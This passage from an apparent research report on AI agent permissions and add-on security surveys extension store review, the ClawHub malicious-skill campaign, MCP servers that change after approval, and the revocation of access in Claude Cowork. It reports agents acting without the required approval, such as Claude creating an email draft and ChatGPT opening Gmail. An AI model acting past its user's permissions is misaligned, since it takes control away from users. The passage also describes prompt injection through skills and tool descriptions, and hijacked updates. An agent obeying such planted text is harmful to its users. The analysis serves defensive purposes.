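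Their clearest example is the Claude chatbot, which let users mark a tool as always allowed, blocked or needing approval. Even with the tool set to need approval, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and a technical record in the browser showed that the system had decided no approval was necessary. The user received no notice. Users could prevent such decisions only by blocking the tool completely.

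Codex was more open, because its reviewer was off by default and had its own setting. But users could only turn it on or off for all tools in a session at once. They could not, for example, let it approve web searches while approving emails themselves. ChatGPT's agent mode offered even less control. The researchers found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT required permission to do so elsewhere.

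Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can give people the appearance of control while a hidden model makes some of the decisions. Yan's results make this more worrying, because participants felt in control even when their rules gave them less protection.

Part of the criticism is weaker for coding agents. OpenAI has published its reviewer's policy and lets users change it. Claude Code users can read the default rules and add their own, and companies can specify which repositories and websites they trust. But a model interprets these policies, so a user who has read them still can't predict exactly what the reviewer will do with a particular command.

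None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed combined less work for the user with formally defined policies and deterministic enforcement. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, 11 defined their policies formally and 12 enforced them deterministically. Of the 12 that tried to reduce the user's work, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal policies. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A came close to combining all three, but it lacks a complete formal definition and relies on enforcement code from outside developers. PRUDENTIA asks the user too often. None of the 21 included a proof that its enforcement software was correct, and few let users change their permissions later.

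Michael and Roesner think a system could combine all three qualities, since several proposals already combine two. Enforcement seems achievable, because checking an action against a precise rule is an ordinary programming task. Getting a precise rule from someone who does not want to write one is harder. Software has to infer the rule from a short request or a general preference, and it can infer the wrong one. If Yan's tool classifier labels a tool that deletes files as read-only, predictable enforcement will allow the deletion every time.

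## Review of add-ons and control of their updates

A rule about a tool protects the user only while the tool stays the same. The tool's author can release a new version, and a company that runs the tool on its own servers can change it without a release. Browser makers have tried to manage such changes through extension stores, which review add-ons before offering them and restrict later changes. ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, had almost no such review when attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026.

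### What a reviewer can check

In pre-publication review, a person or program examines an add-on before a store makes it available. The reviewer has the submitted package and any information the store has about the publisher. For the imaginary Recipe Saver extension, the reviewer could read the code, ask why a recipe tool might need access to bookmarks, and look up the publisher's other extensions.

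The package does not show what the developer's server will do. If Recipe Saver sent recipes to a server for formatting, the developer could start selling the data to advertisers without changing the extension. The developer could also sell Recipe Saver itself. The buyer would acquire its users and the permissions they had granted to the seller, and could then write an update that the original reviewer never saw.

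A store can review updates as well as new add-ons. According to Google's *Check on your review status*, the Chrome Web Store reviews every new version. Review can still miss changes on an add-on's server or a change of owner, because neither has to produce a suspicious package.

### How Firefox and Chrome reviewed extensions

*CrossFire* (2016) describes Mozilla's manual vetting as the basis of Firefox extension security at the time. It also points out that, because Firefox did not isolate extensions from each other, someone vetting a single extension could miss harm that arose only in combination with another. Mozilla also began to require its own signature on extensions. This signature shows that an extension has been through Mozilla's process, whereas the Authenticode signature on an ActiveX control identified its publisher.

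In 2009, Google let most new Chrome extensions go live without review. It later turned to automation. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's detection system, WebEval. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly a tenth of all submissions, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. WebEval had a detection rate of 96.5%, but that rate excludes any malicious extensions that nobody found.

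Fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection, but one mistake in a popular store can affect many people. *Hulk* (2014), which tested 48,000 Chrome extensions, found a malicious one that affected 5.5 million users.

Google announced tighter rules in October 2018. According to XDA Developers (2020), the rules changed the review process, required readable code and made two-step verification compulsory for developers' accounts. Stricter review can hurt honest developers. In May 2020 the new rules appeared to catch two legitimate extensions, Pushbullet and Join, though Google approved both again within days.

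Every item in the Chrome Web Store now goes through automated review, and people also review some items, especially those that request sensitive permissions. Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* describes regular manual reviews of items that pose a higher risk to users.

### Malicious extensions that stayed in the store

Despite these checks, some malicious extensions remained available for a long time. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examines 10,426 extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023 for containing malware. On average, Google removed an extension 380 days after its last update. For one extension, TeleApp, the gap was eight and a half years.

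The average of 380 days and the 25 minutes that Jagpal and colleagues reported come from studies of different periods and different extensions. Hsu and colleagues used data from a service that copied the store once a day, so it would have missed many extensions that Google caught within minutes. Both results can be true if review catches most malware quickly and takes a long time to find the rest.

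The date of the last update is also an imperfect starting point. An extension may have been malicious for several versions before that update. Or it may have been harmless for part of the 380 days, because extensions at the time could load new code from a server without an update.

Hsu and colleagues count 280 million users of malicious extensions by adding together the users of each one. This counts someone with two such extensions twice, so fewer people were affected. Ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions. Among rated extensions, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for malicious ones and 5 for those with no known problems.

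Google could probably have found some of these extensions sooner by comparing their code with that of extensions it had already removed. In one group of nine screenshot extensions with the same background script, Google removed three for policy violations, one each in January, February and March 2023. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez found in *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) that 86% of extensions that broke the store's rules were extremely similar to ones Google had previously vetted.

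A publisher's record is useful too. Developers with one malicious extension had published an average of 4.9, and one developer still had 434 extensions in the store after Google removed 1,041 of its others for malware. A store could check new uploads against this history without analyzing any code.

Review has done much less about developers' honest mistakes. Hsu and colleagues looked at 184 extensions in which researchers had identified vulnerabilities in 2021. Half were still in the store and still vulnerable two years after disclosure. As far as Hsu and colleagues knew, Google's review could not detect such flaws. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can use the extension's permissions without submitting anything to the store.

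### Hijacked updates and the ban on remote code

Even a careful publisher with a good record can lose control of an extension. In December 2024, attackers gained access to the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, a data security company, and published a malicious update to its extension. Google already required two-step verification. Other developers were also victims, and *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a report that 35 Chrome extensions were hijacked.

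An update at least passes through the store, where Google has a chance to stop it. Under Manifest V2, an extension could also load scripts from any web address, so its developer could change what it did without submitting an update. Manifest V3 bans this. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files. According to Google's *Manifest V3*, Google banned such code because it let extensions run programs nobody had reviewed.

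Extensions may still download data. Recipe Saver could fetch a list of supported recipe websites, or a setting that turns one of its existing features on or off, but not a script that adds a new feature. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* also forbids an extension to include an interpreter that runs complex commands from a remote source, even if the commands arrive as data. According to a policy email that Van Damme (2024) posted to a developers' forum in *Announcement*, the principle behind these rules is that a reviewer should be able to work out everything an extension does from the submitted code.

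The ban is a better safeguard than a promise from the developer, but it took effect slowly because it applied only to Manifest V3. In July 2023, almost 62% of extensions still used Manifest V2. The ban also doesn't stop an extension from sending data to a server, where the operator can do anything with it.

Malicious extensions have continued to appear. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, August 2026) describes a group of Chrome and Edge extensions that stole saved logins. In an earlier case, described in *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (Security Boulevard, 2026), 16 extensions, 15 of them in the Chrome Web Store, gave their operator access to victims' ChatGPT sessions. The operator could read past conversations and reach any services the victim had connected, such as Google Drive or Slack. Victims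 might therefore have exposed their work files through the chatbot without ever giving a browser extension access to them.

The two kinds of add-on now also share risks in the browser. In September 2026, researchers showed in a demonstration called BragJack that a single malicious extension could take control of the AI assistants in five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026).

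### The attack on ClawHub

Agents also have add-ons, which are easier to publish than browser extensions. ClawHub distributes add-ons called skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there.

Koi Security, a company that studies malicious software packages, began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign, later known as ClawHavoc, on 1 February. The malicious skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts that by 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The marketplace did not verify publishers' identities, so it could not have distinguished these accounts from those of legitimate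 newcomers.

Later studies found much lower rates of malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier counts and adds a new one. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the verdicts of the marketplace's automated reviewer.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Koi Security's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
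| Later count on ClawHub | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | About 8% |
| Snyk, on ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ClawHub's reviewer, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The falling share does not by itself show that ClawHub became safer. The marketplace grew quickly, and each count used a different method. A few attackers also heavily influenced the early figures. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns, with 86.3% using the same delivery method. A single campaign could therefore change the rate considerably.

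The table counts only skills that someone judged malicious, so its rates are far below the 26.1% of skills that *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged for potentially dangerous patterns.

### ClawHub's new checks

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was putting skills through a review before publication. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe how it works:

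1. One scanner looks for dangerous patterns in the skill's code and text, such as commands that delete files.
2. VirusTotal checks the bundled files with about 70 antivirus programs.
3. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would let an agent do.
4. ClawScan, an automated reviewer based almost entirely on GPT-5.5, considers these results along with the skill's origin and other records. It then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

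ClawHub also produces a card describing each skill. Koc and colleagues propose that ClawHub sign approved skills too, but it had not started doing so.

The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. At least one flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the skills that ClawScan labeled suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it labeled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206.

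Koc and colleagues say the scanners disagree because they examine different things. VirusTotal recognizes known malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive power and poor disclosure. That is a good reason to use several scanners, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate. ClawScan receives VirusTotal's results before it reaches a verdict, so their agreement on malicious skills may partly reflect ClawScan's reliance on VirusTotal. Such reliance would be risky, since Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez found that antivirus programs detected only 1% of the Chrome Web Store extensions that Google had flagged as malware.

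ClawScan labeled 37.8% of skills suspicious, which means only that the user should look more closely before trusting them. One was a controller for Roku streaming devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also included poorly disclosed ways for others to send it commands. By contrast, ClawScan gave a clean label to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer because the skill disclosed what it did, even though SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100.

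These distinctions are sensible, but users may soon ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of skills. Chrome's broadest permission warning had the same problem when most popular extensions triggered it.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed about three times as many malicious skills as ClawScan found in a collection of similar size. They used a different copy of the marketplace and different criteria, so the gap does not measure how many ClawScan missed. It does suggest that a clean label is not enough to establish that a skill is safe.

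### Reviewing plain-language instructions

A reviewer of browser extensions can rely on code having much the same effect on every computer. The effect of a skill's instructions can vary because a model interprets them in light of the user's task. If a skill says to "clear out old files when finished", one model might delete the temporary files it created, while another might delete the user's files. An unchanged skill that passed review could also behave differently six months later because the user's agent had switched to a new model.

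Chrome's ban on remote code is especially hard to copy for agents. An extension may not interpret complex commands that come from outside its package, but an agent does this whenever it follows a web page's instructions for installing a program. A marketplace could reject skills that tell the agent to fetch further instructions, but the agent would still read web pages, emails and files in its ordinary work, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. The reviewed skill is only a small part of the text that determines what the agent does.

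Harm can also depend on the instructions and the code together. Zhao and colleagues found a skill for editing presentations that sent the finished file to an outside server. The instructions called this step a backup, which sounds routine, and many legitimate programs upload files. A reviewer had to read both the instructions and the code to see that the skill was taking the user's presentation.

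Models can read the text and code of every submission, which would be very expensive to pay people to do. They can also compare a skill's stated purpose with its instructions to the agent. ClawScan has already done this for tens of thousands of skills. However, its verdicts depend on the model it uses, and Koc and colleagues warn that a different model could move the boundary between clean and suspicious. A model that reads a stranger's skill is also at risk of prompt injection.

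Zhao and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on the model's judgement. Their scanner, SCS, uses a model to translate a skill's instructions into a simple program of basic operations, such as reading a file or sending data, and then connects that program to the skill's real code. SCS applies fixed rules to track each piece of data through both, including where it came from, how sensitive it is and what the skill can do with it. CaMeL labels data in a similar way while an agent is running, but SCS does so before anyone installs the skill.

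Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, using five models for the translation. On average, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. The second figure would be much lower in a real marketplace, where malicious skills are rare. These results imply that SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless skills. At that rate, scanning the 66,157 skills from ClawHub would produce more than 15,000 false alarms while finding about 600 malicious skills. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, but a scanner like this needs a second stage to check the skills it flags. Zhao and colleagues used further tests and manual audits to confirm their 627 cases.

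Another option is to run each skill in a sandbox and watch what the agent does. Hulk tested extensions this way in 2014, exposing each one to more than a million web addresses. Koc and colleagues think this would give the most accurate picture of a skill's risk but would be hard to do for a whole marketplace. The tester would also have to choose which models and tasks to try, since it would be impossible to try them all.

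These difficulties have mattered less so far because most attacks on ClawHub used familiar methods. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its 703 skills as ordinary software supply-chain abuse adapted to a new kind of package. Antivirus checks, publisher records and comparisons with known malware should work against many of them, as they do against malicious extensions. Once those checks improve, attackers may rely more on plain-language instructions, and the evidence that review works against these is much weaker.

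### MCP servers that change after approval

Users of MCP servers have less protection. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) surveyed the entire public MCP registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. It notes that the registry largely lacks the signing, proof of origin and automated malware review that older software registries have developed. Vetting seems to vary among other MCP registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports vulnerable servers in four of them, at rates from 1.2% to 4.44%, and suggests that the lowest rate reflects better vetting.

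Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% really had one. Most of these servers accepted connections without proper authentication. A server's popularity had almost no relation to how many weaknesses the scanner found, much as ratings were no help in identifying malware in the Chrome Web Store.

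Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had at least one silent change, meaning an update that changed the server's description or destination but not its identifiers. For most of these servers, only the description changed, perhaps to fix a spelling mistake or mention a new feature.

A change of host is more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host while keeping their names. If a user had approved such a server, the agent could start sending data to another computer without MCP notifying the user. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious and thinks most were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

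An early review would have gone out of date quickly. Of the servers that changed at all, at least half had done so by the end of their first day.

Tool descriptions are especially sensitive because a malicious one can work as a prompt injection. The registry doesn't record them, so it cannot show how often servers change them, and a server could change one after the user had approved it without leaving a trace there. Researchers have demonstrated in the lab that a trusted server can later become malicious, which they call a rug pull, but Kraishan's survey cannot establish how often this happens to real users.

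Studies also disagree about how many descriptions are malicious. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious cases in 14,353 servers. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions across four registries, some by developers who apparently did not realize that their wording could confuse an agent. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which audited 414 servers on the open internet that July, reports findings of this type on 47 of them. That audit examined running servers, whereas Kraishan searched source code for known patterns, and the two may have defined malicious descriptions differently. Until researchers check a shared sample by hand, none of these numbers is a reliable estimate.

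### Holding a tool to its approved version

Some protection against updates doesn't require anyone to understand what changed. With pinning, the user's software records a server's address and a digital fingerprint of its package at approval, then stops if either changes. Kraishan recommends pinning, and also wants the registry to keep every version of each tool description and to require fresh consent when a server moves to a new host.

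Asking users about every change would soon lead to consent fatigue, but changes of host are rare. Kraishan counted 441 in 37,160 updates, so a prompt for each would interrupt users after only about 1.2% of updates, and it would give them information specific enough to act on. Changes to tool descriptions could be far more common. The software might compare the old and new text and ask only if the new version mentions another tool or a new kind of data, though it would probably need a model to decide that.

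Pinning a tool to an approved version also preserves that version's vulnerabilities, because the agent misses updates that repair them. Browser add-ons suggest that this would be a common problem. In the Chrome Web Store, 60% of extensions had never received an update, and many Java users went without security fixes that Oracle had already released. A registry could help by reviewing urgent repairs first and showing users exactly what had changed. Automatic updates are probably still better for a tool that has little access and comes from a well-run publisher, but a short delay for review seems worthwhile for one that can send money or read a whole inbox.

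None of this works fully for a server that runs on its operator's computers, because the operator can change the program while keeping the same name, address and tool descriptions. Voice assistants already have this problem. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found developers could change the server side after approval. A registry can test a remote server repeatedly, but the operator still controls how the server handles the next request. The user's remaining protection is to limit what the agent sends to the server, so that one that looks up train times never receives the contents of an inbox.

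## Revoking access and retiring features

People may stop needing a tool, or stop trusting it, long after they gave it access. Suppose a user let the imaginary Recipe Saver extension read their bookmarks but has changed their mind. Revoking the grant removes that one permission and leaves the extension's others in place. Disabling the extension stops it completely, and either the user or the browser maker can do it. A browser maker can also retire an interface, for example by removing the functions that let extensions read bookmarks, so that no extension can read them even if the user wants it to.

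Revoking access works only if someone remembers granting it and can find the setting. Retiring a feature also protects people who have forgotten or can't find the setting, but it takes the feature away from those who were using it safely.

### How Chrome removed NPAPI

Attackers had exploited plugins for years, and Google also blamed the 1990s design of NPAPI, the plugin interface, for crashes and complicated code. Google removed it from Chrome over two years:

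1. On 23 September 2013, Google announced the plan. From that day, the Chrome Web Store accepted no new extensions containing NPAPI plugins.
2. In January 2014, Chrome began to block plugins on web pages by default. A temporary allowlist exempted the most popular ones, apart from any that Chrome already blocked for security reasons. Users and companies could allow others.
3. In spring 2014, Chrome for Linux dropped NPAPI early. That summer, Chrome 37 made the block harder to bypass on other systems.
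4. In January 2015, Google removed the allowlist, so Chrome blocked every plugin unless the user allowed it on a particular site.
5. In April 2015, Chrome turned NPAPI off by default. Advanced users and companies could temporarily turn it back on.
6. In September 2015, Google removed that override, and NPAPI with it.

Google had originally hoped to finish before the end of 2014. It also relaxed a rule that would have stopped developers from updating existing NPAPI extensions after May 2014, because the rule would have blocked security fixes for people who still used them.

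Google knew how many people each step would affect, because Chrome collected anonymous usage data. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, gives the share of Chrome users who launched each major plugin in a month:

| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
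| Facebook | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

The allowlist exempted most of these plugins from blocking, so the declines probably came largely from websites and plugin makers moving to newer technology. The declines were also uneven, and Google went ahead even though one Chrome user in nine still launched Silverlight every month.

Developers had several replacements for NPAPI. *Google Chrome Continues Phase-Out of Old Netscape APIs* (Weiss, 2014) reports Google's view that ordinary web technology could now do most of what had required it. Programs that needed fast native code could use Native Client, which ran the code in a sandbox. Extensions could exchange messages with programs outside the browser through a new interface, Native Messaging. Those programs could still have the user's full powers, but a web page could no longer load them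 into the browser.

### People who still needed plugins

The early removal on Linux drew complaints on a Chromium developers' mailing list, in the 2014 thread *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*. Hector Garcia wrote that Mexico's tax office required Java and Silverlight for paying taxes online, and that the country had about 40 million taxpayers. Another participant asked how many of them used Linux, and Garcia had acknowledged that nearly all accountants used Internet Explorer on Windows. The 40 million is therefore not a count of people who lost access, although Windows users were also due to lose NPAPI in Chrome.

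Google had better data on the size of the problem. Each affected plugin had been launched in the previous 30 days by fewer than 0.7% of Chrome's Linux users. But a rarely used feature can still be important. Another participant, Alaa Murad, pointed out that someone might log in to a bank only once a month. A monthly count would include that person but could easily miss someone who needs a plugin once a year to file a tax return.

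Richard Lloyd pointed out that people who maintain servers used Java to see a server's screen remotely while it restarted. The viewer was built into the server's own web page, so they could not switch to another program. Matt Giuca, a Google engineer, replied that Google was removing NPAPI for security reasons, but was removing it early on Linux because it had rebuilt Chrome's interface there. Supporting NPAPI in the new interface would have required writing code that Google needed for only a few months.

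Some users responded by going back to Chrome 34, the last Linux version with NPAPI. Stuart Morgan, another participant, called this very dangerous because they would miss every later security fix and be less safe on all websites just to keep using a few. He advised them to use a current version of Chrome for most browsing and another browser for the pages that needed a plugin. Retiring a feature can make some people less safe if they have no easy way to reach the services that depend on it.

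### Flash and the old Firefox add-ons

Flash lasted longer because so many sites used it. When Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would end Flash, it gave developers almost three and a half years' notice. Google reported that month that 17% of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash on a given day, down from 80% in 2014. Adobe also built a cutoff into later versions of the Flash player that blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021, even if nobody had removed the player.

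Despite the long notice, some institutions still missed the deadline. The South African Revenue Service had tax forms that required Flash, and in January 2021 it released its own browser so that people could keep filing them.

Mozilla retired two Firefox interfaces in 2017. In March, Firefox 52 dropped NPAPI for everything except Flash. In November, Firefox 57 stopped running the old add-ons, which could change almost any part of the browser, and accepted only WebExtensions, which use limited interfaces much like Chrome's. Mozilla had announced the add-on change in August 2015. Organizations using the long-term support version of Firefox could keep the old add-ons until September 2018.

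The old add-ons' full privileges were a security risk, and the add-ons depended so closely on Firefox's internal code that Mozilla could not improve the browser without breaking some of them. But their close ties to that code had also made them useful. Before Mozilla deleted the old add-ons, volunteers saved 19,450 of them, by 14,274 developers. This number overstates the loss, because some authors rewrote their add-ons and others had probably abandoned theirs years before. DownThemAll, a popular download manager, returned as a WebExtension in 2019, almost two years after Firefox 57, without some of its old functions.

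### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

The most disputed retirement affected ad blockers. Under Manifest V2, a blocker could use an interface called webRequest to receive the details of each request before Chrome sent it, then run its own code to decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, most extensions must instead use declarativeNetRequest to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, which Chrome then applies itself.

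Google argued that this was better for privacy, because a blocker no longer needed to see everything the user loaded. It also expected pages to load faster if Chrome did not have to wait for an extension's code.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Raymond Hill (the developer of uBlock Origin), replied that fixed rules could not do everything that code could. Chrome also limited the number of rules, and advertisers could change their methods faster than developers could update a rule list inside a packaged extension. The critics also distrusted Google's motives, because the company earns most of its money from advertising.

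Critics had good answers to both of Google's arguments. Extensions can still use webRequest to watch traffic without blocking it, so a malicious one can record which sites a user visits. On speed, Ghostery, which makes an ad blocker, tested five blockers in 2019 and found that four typically took less than a millisecond to decide whether to block a request. A delay that small would be hard for a user to notice, though Ghostery had an interest in the result.

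Google made concessions. It delayed the deadline several times, and in late 2023 it raised the number of rule lists an extension could have active at once from 10 to 50. It also let extensions add many more rules without an update.

Ordinary ad blocking seems to have survived the move to Manifest V3. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on websites that carry ads and found no statistically significant reduction in the number of ads or trackers blocked. Some of the new versions blocked slightly more trackers. This doesn't rule out a small decline, and it is little evidence of how the change affected people who used a blocker's advanced functions. At its release, for example, Hill's uBlock Origin Lite for Manifest V3 lacked the original's dynamic filtering, which let users write their own rules for what each site could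 load.

The critics were right that some users would lose control, but the evidence does not support the prediction that ad blockers would stop working. People who wanted the old functions could switch to Firefox, which kept the blocking form of webRequest.

### Why browser makers could retire features

Most websites that used NPAPI had a replacement for it. Only some agent features do. For example, a company can give an agent a limited OAuth token instead of a password to type into a form. But there is no substitute for reading untrusted text, which is the source of prompt injection.

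Browser makers could also measure usage. A company that runs an agent can similarly count calls to each tool, and may know what task the user was trying to complete. Nobody has this data for MCP as a whole, since people can connect servers to many different agents and run some of them privately. Even good counts would have the weakness Murad identified. An agent might use a payroll tool once a month and a web search thousands of times, yet losing the payroll tool could be far worse.

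A few companies supplied most of the browsers people used. Weiss puts Chrome at 45.1% of browser use worldwide in June 2014 and Internet Explorer at 19.9%. Mozilla was restricting plugins too, so a website that depended on NPAPI could not expect its visitors' browsers to support it for long. The concentration of the browser market also let Google decide what ad blockers could do, so its interest in advertising mattered.

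Control over some agents is even more concentrated. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 to let the chatbot use outside services, such as travel sites. These plugins were connections to services on their makers' servers, not native programs. OpenAI stopped users from starting new conversations with them on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. It could act this quickly because the plugins were still in beta, ran in only one product and had a successor, customized versions of ChatGPT called GPTs.

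However, GPTs could also send data to outside services, through functions called actions. OpenAI had retired an interface but kept most of its capabilities, whereas web pages that moved from NPAPI to ordinary web technology lost access to the user's files. Retiring a feature improves security only if its replacement is safer.

A single company would find it much harder to retire a feature of MCP. If OpenAI stopped supporting a type of server, users could connect those servers to another agent, including an open-source one they run themselves. They might then lose the first agent's other protections, much as people who went back to Chrome 34 stopped getting security updates.

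Google also set an end date for its exceptions. A company that turned NPAPI back on in April 2015 knew it had until September to replace its plugins. Permissions for agents often have no end date, so an "always allow" setting can remain active after the task it was chosen for is done. Employers can prevent this in some products. Anthropic says an organization can turn off lasting "always allow" choices in cloud sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, and require a new approval for each call to a restricted tool. But then users get too many prompts again. Permissions that expire after a task or a month would probably be a better compromise for most users.

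### WebMCP and its warnings

Clicking through websites is an agent feature that could be retired, because it is slow and it is hard to tell from a click what it will do. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a site offer an agent defined tools instead. The W3C Community Group traces it partly to a developer named Nahas, who realized that agents could rely on the browser for logins because users had already logged in there. The Microsoft Edge team introduced the proposal in August 2025 as a joint effort with Google.

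A travel site, for example, could offer a tool that takes two cities and a date and returns flights. The agent would not have to work out which box holds the departure city or how the calendar opens. According to Google (2026), the tools run visibly on the page, and a site can have the user confirm a sensitive action such as a purchase. In Chrome, frames from other sites can offer tools only if the page permits it.

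Defined tools could also make permissions clearer. A user could let an agent search for flights but not book them, without anyone having to interpret clicks. This is similar to ceLLMate's approach, except that the site describes its functions to the agent instead of describing web requests to a separate enforcer.

But the descriptions come from the site and may be false. In separate guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) warns that a site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. An honest site's tool can also return text that a stranger planted, for instance in a comment. Google recommends limiting which sites the agent can contact and assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or a label clearly shows that it only reads data. The label also comes from the site, so it gives no protection against a malicious site. Google states that because of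 how language models work, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", and its guidance for websites contains a similar warning.

WebMCP also makes revocation harder in one respect. An agent connected through OAuth has its own token, which the user can revoke without logging out. An agent using WebMCP can act in the user's existing browser session, so the site may have no separate access to withdraw. The user would then have to limit the agent in the browser or log out of the site.

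WebMCP cannot replace clicking yet. In October 2026, Google was still offering it as an origin trial, which lets websites try an experimental Chrome feature for a limited time. Complex sites may need considerable changes to support it, and an agent can discover a site's tools only by visiting it. If a browser maker stopped agents from clicking today, the agents would lose access to most of the web. A browser could more realistically make the change gradually, by first requiring defined tools for payments, measuring how many sites offer them, and leaving clicking available elsewhere.

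### Taking back file access in Claude Cowork

Revoking a single grant should be easier than retiring an interface, because it affects only one user. In tests in late May and early June 2026, however, Michael and Roesner found that users who had allowed Claude Cowork to read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their permissions if the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

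Researchers have often overlooked revocation too. Only six of the 21 proposals in the same survey clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions.

Anthropic has since solved part of the problem in Cowork. On 23 June, it added a way to delete old sessions (Anthropic, 2026). The release notes do not mention permissions, but a user presumably cannot reopen a deleted session and restore its access. Anthropic says users can also change the folders attached to a Cowork project, a workspace for related tasks, after creating it.

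A larger change came on 6 October, when new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual paid plans moved to the company's servers. Tasks that users had already started on their own computers stayed there. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that the tasks on its servers can reach only the folders a user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Closing the app cuts off their access to every folder at once. This is useful in an emergency, but it only pauses access, because the app keeps the user's permissions for the next time it opens.

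Users have finer control over connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. They can block a particular tool or have Claude ask before each use. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes these settings in detail, but for local folders it explains only how to grant access, not how to withdraw one folder during a task. The finding from early summer therefore no longer describes the whole product, but the control that Michael and Roesner looked for still seems to be missing or hard to find.

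Letting users revoke access during a task should be feasible. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the system checks each local file or tool against the user's permissions before a cloud session uses it. If users could remove a folder from those permissions, the next check could refuse access.

Scheduled tasks need particular attention because they can run while the user is away and may continue after the user has forgotten them. Anthropic advises users to pause or delete tasks they no longer need. An expiry date would protect users who don't.

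### What remains after access ends

Suppose a user connects a folder containing a draft resignation letter and asks Cowork to summarize the week's documents for a colleague. Cowork reads the letter, mentions the resignation in the summary and emails the summary to the colleague. It also saves to its memory that the user plans to leave the company. If the user disconnects the folder, Cowork can't read the letter again, but the colleague still has the email and the plan to leave is still in Cowork's memory.

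The user would have to deal with each copy separately:

| What the user does | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the desktop app | Stops cloud tasks from reaching local files | Copies that Cowork has already fetched |
| Blocks the email tool | Prevents Claude from using it again | Emails it has already sent |
| Deletes the task | Removes it from the history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, along with fetched copies | Emails and other outside effects |
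| Deletes the memory | Stops Claude from drawing on that item later | The letter, the task and the email |

Memory is easy to miss because it now extends beyond individual tasks. Since 25 August 2026, Claude has shared memories between chats and Cowork tasks in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A fact from a work folder could influence an unrelated conversation. The same update lets users see, edit and delete each remembered item, and Claude leaves out sensitive topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them. These controls are substantial, but users still have to recognize which memories came from the folder.

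Software could do that for them. A memory system could label each item with the folder or account it came from, much as SOPGuard does with websites. When a user disconnected a folder, the agent could offer to delete everything it had learned there. The labels would sometimes be wrong, but the user would at least have a list to check.

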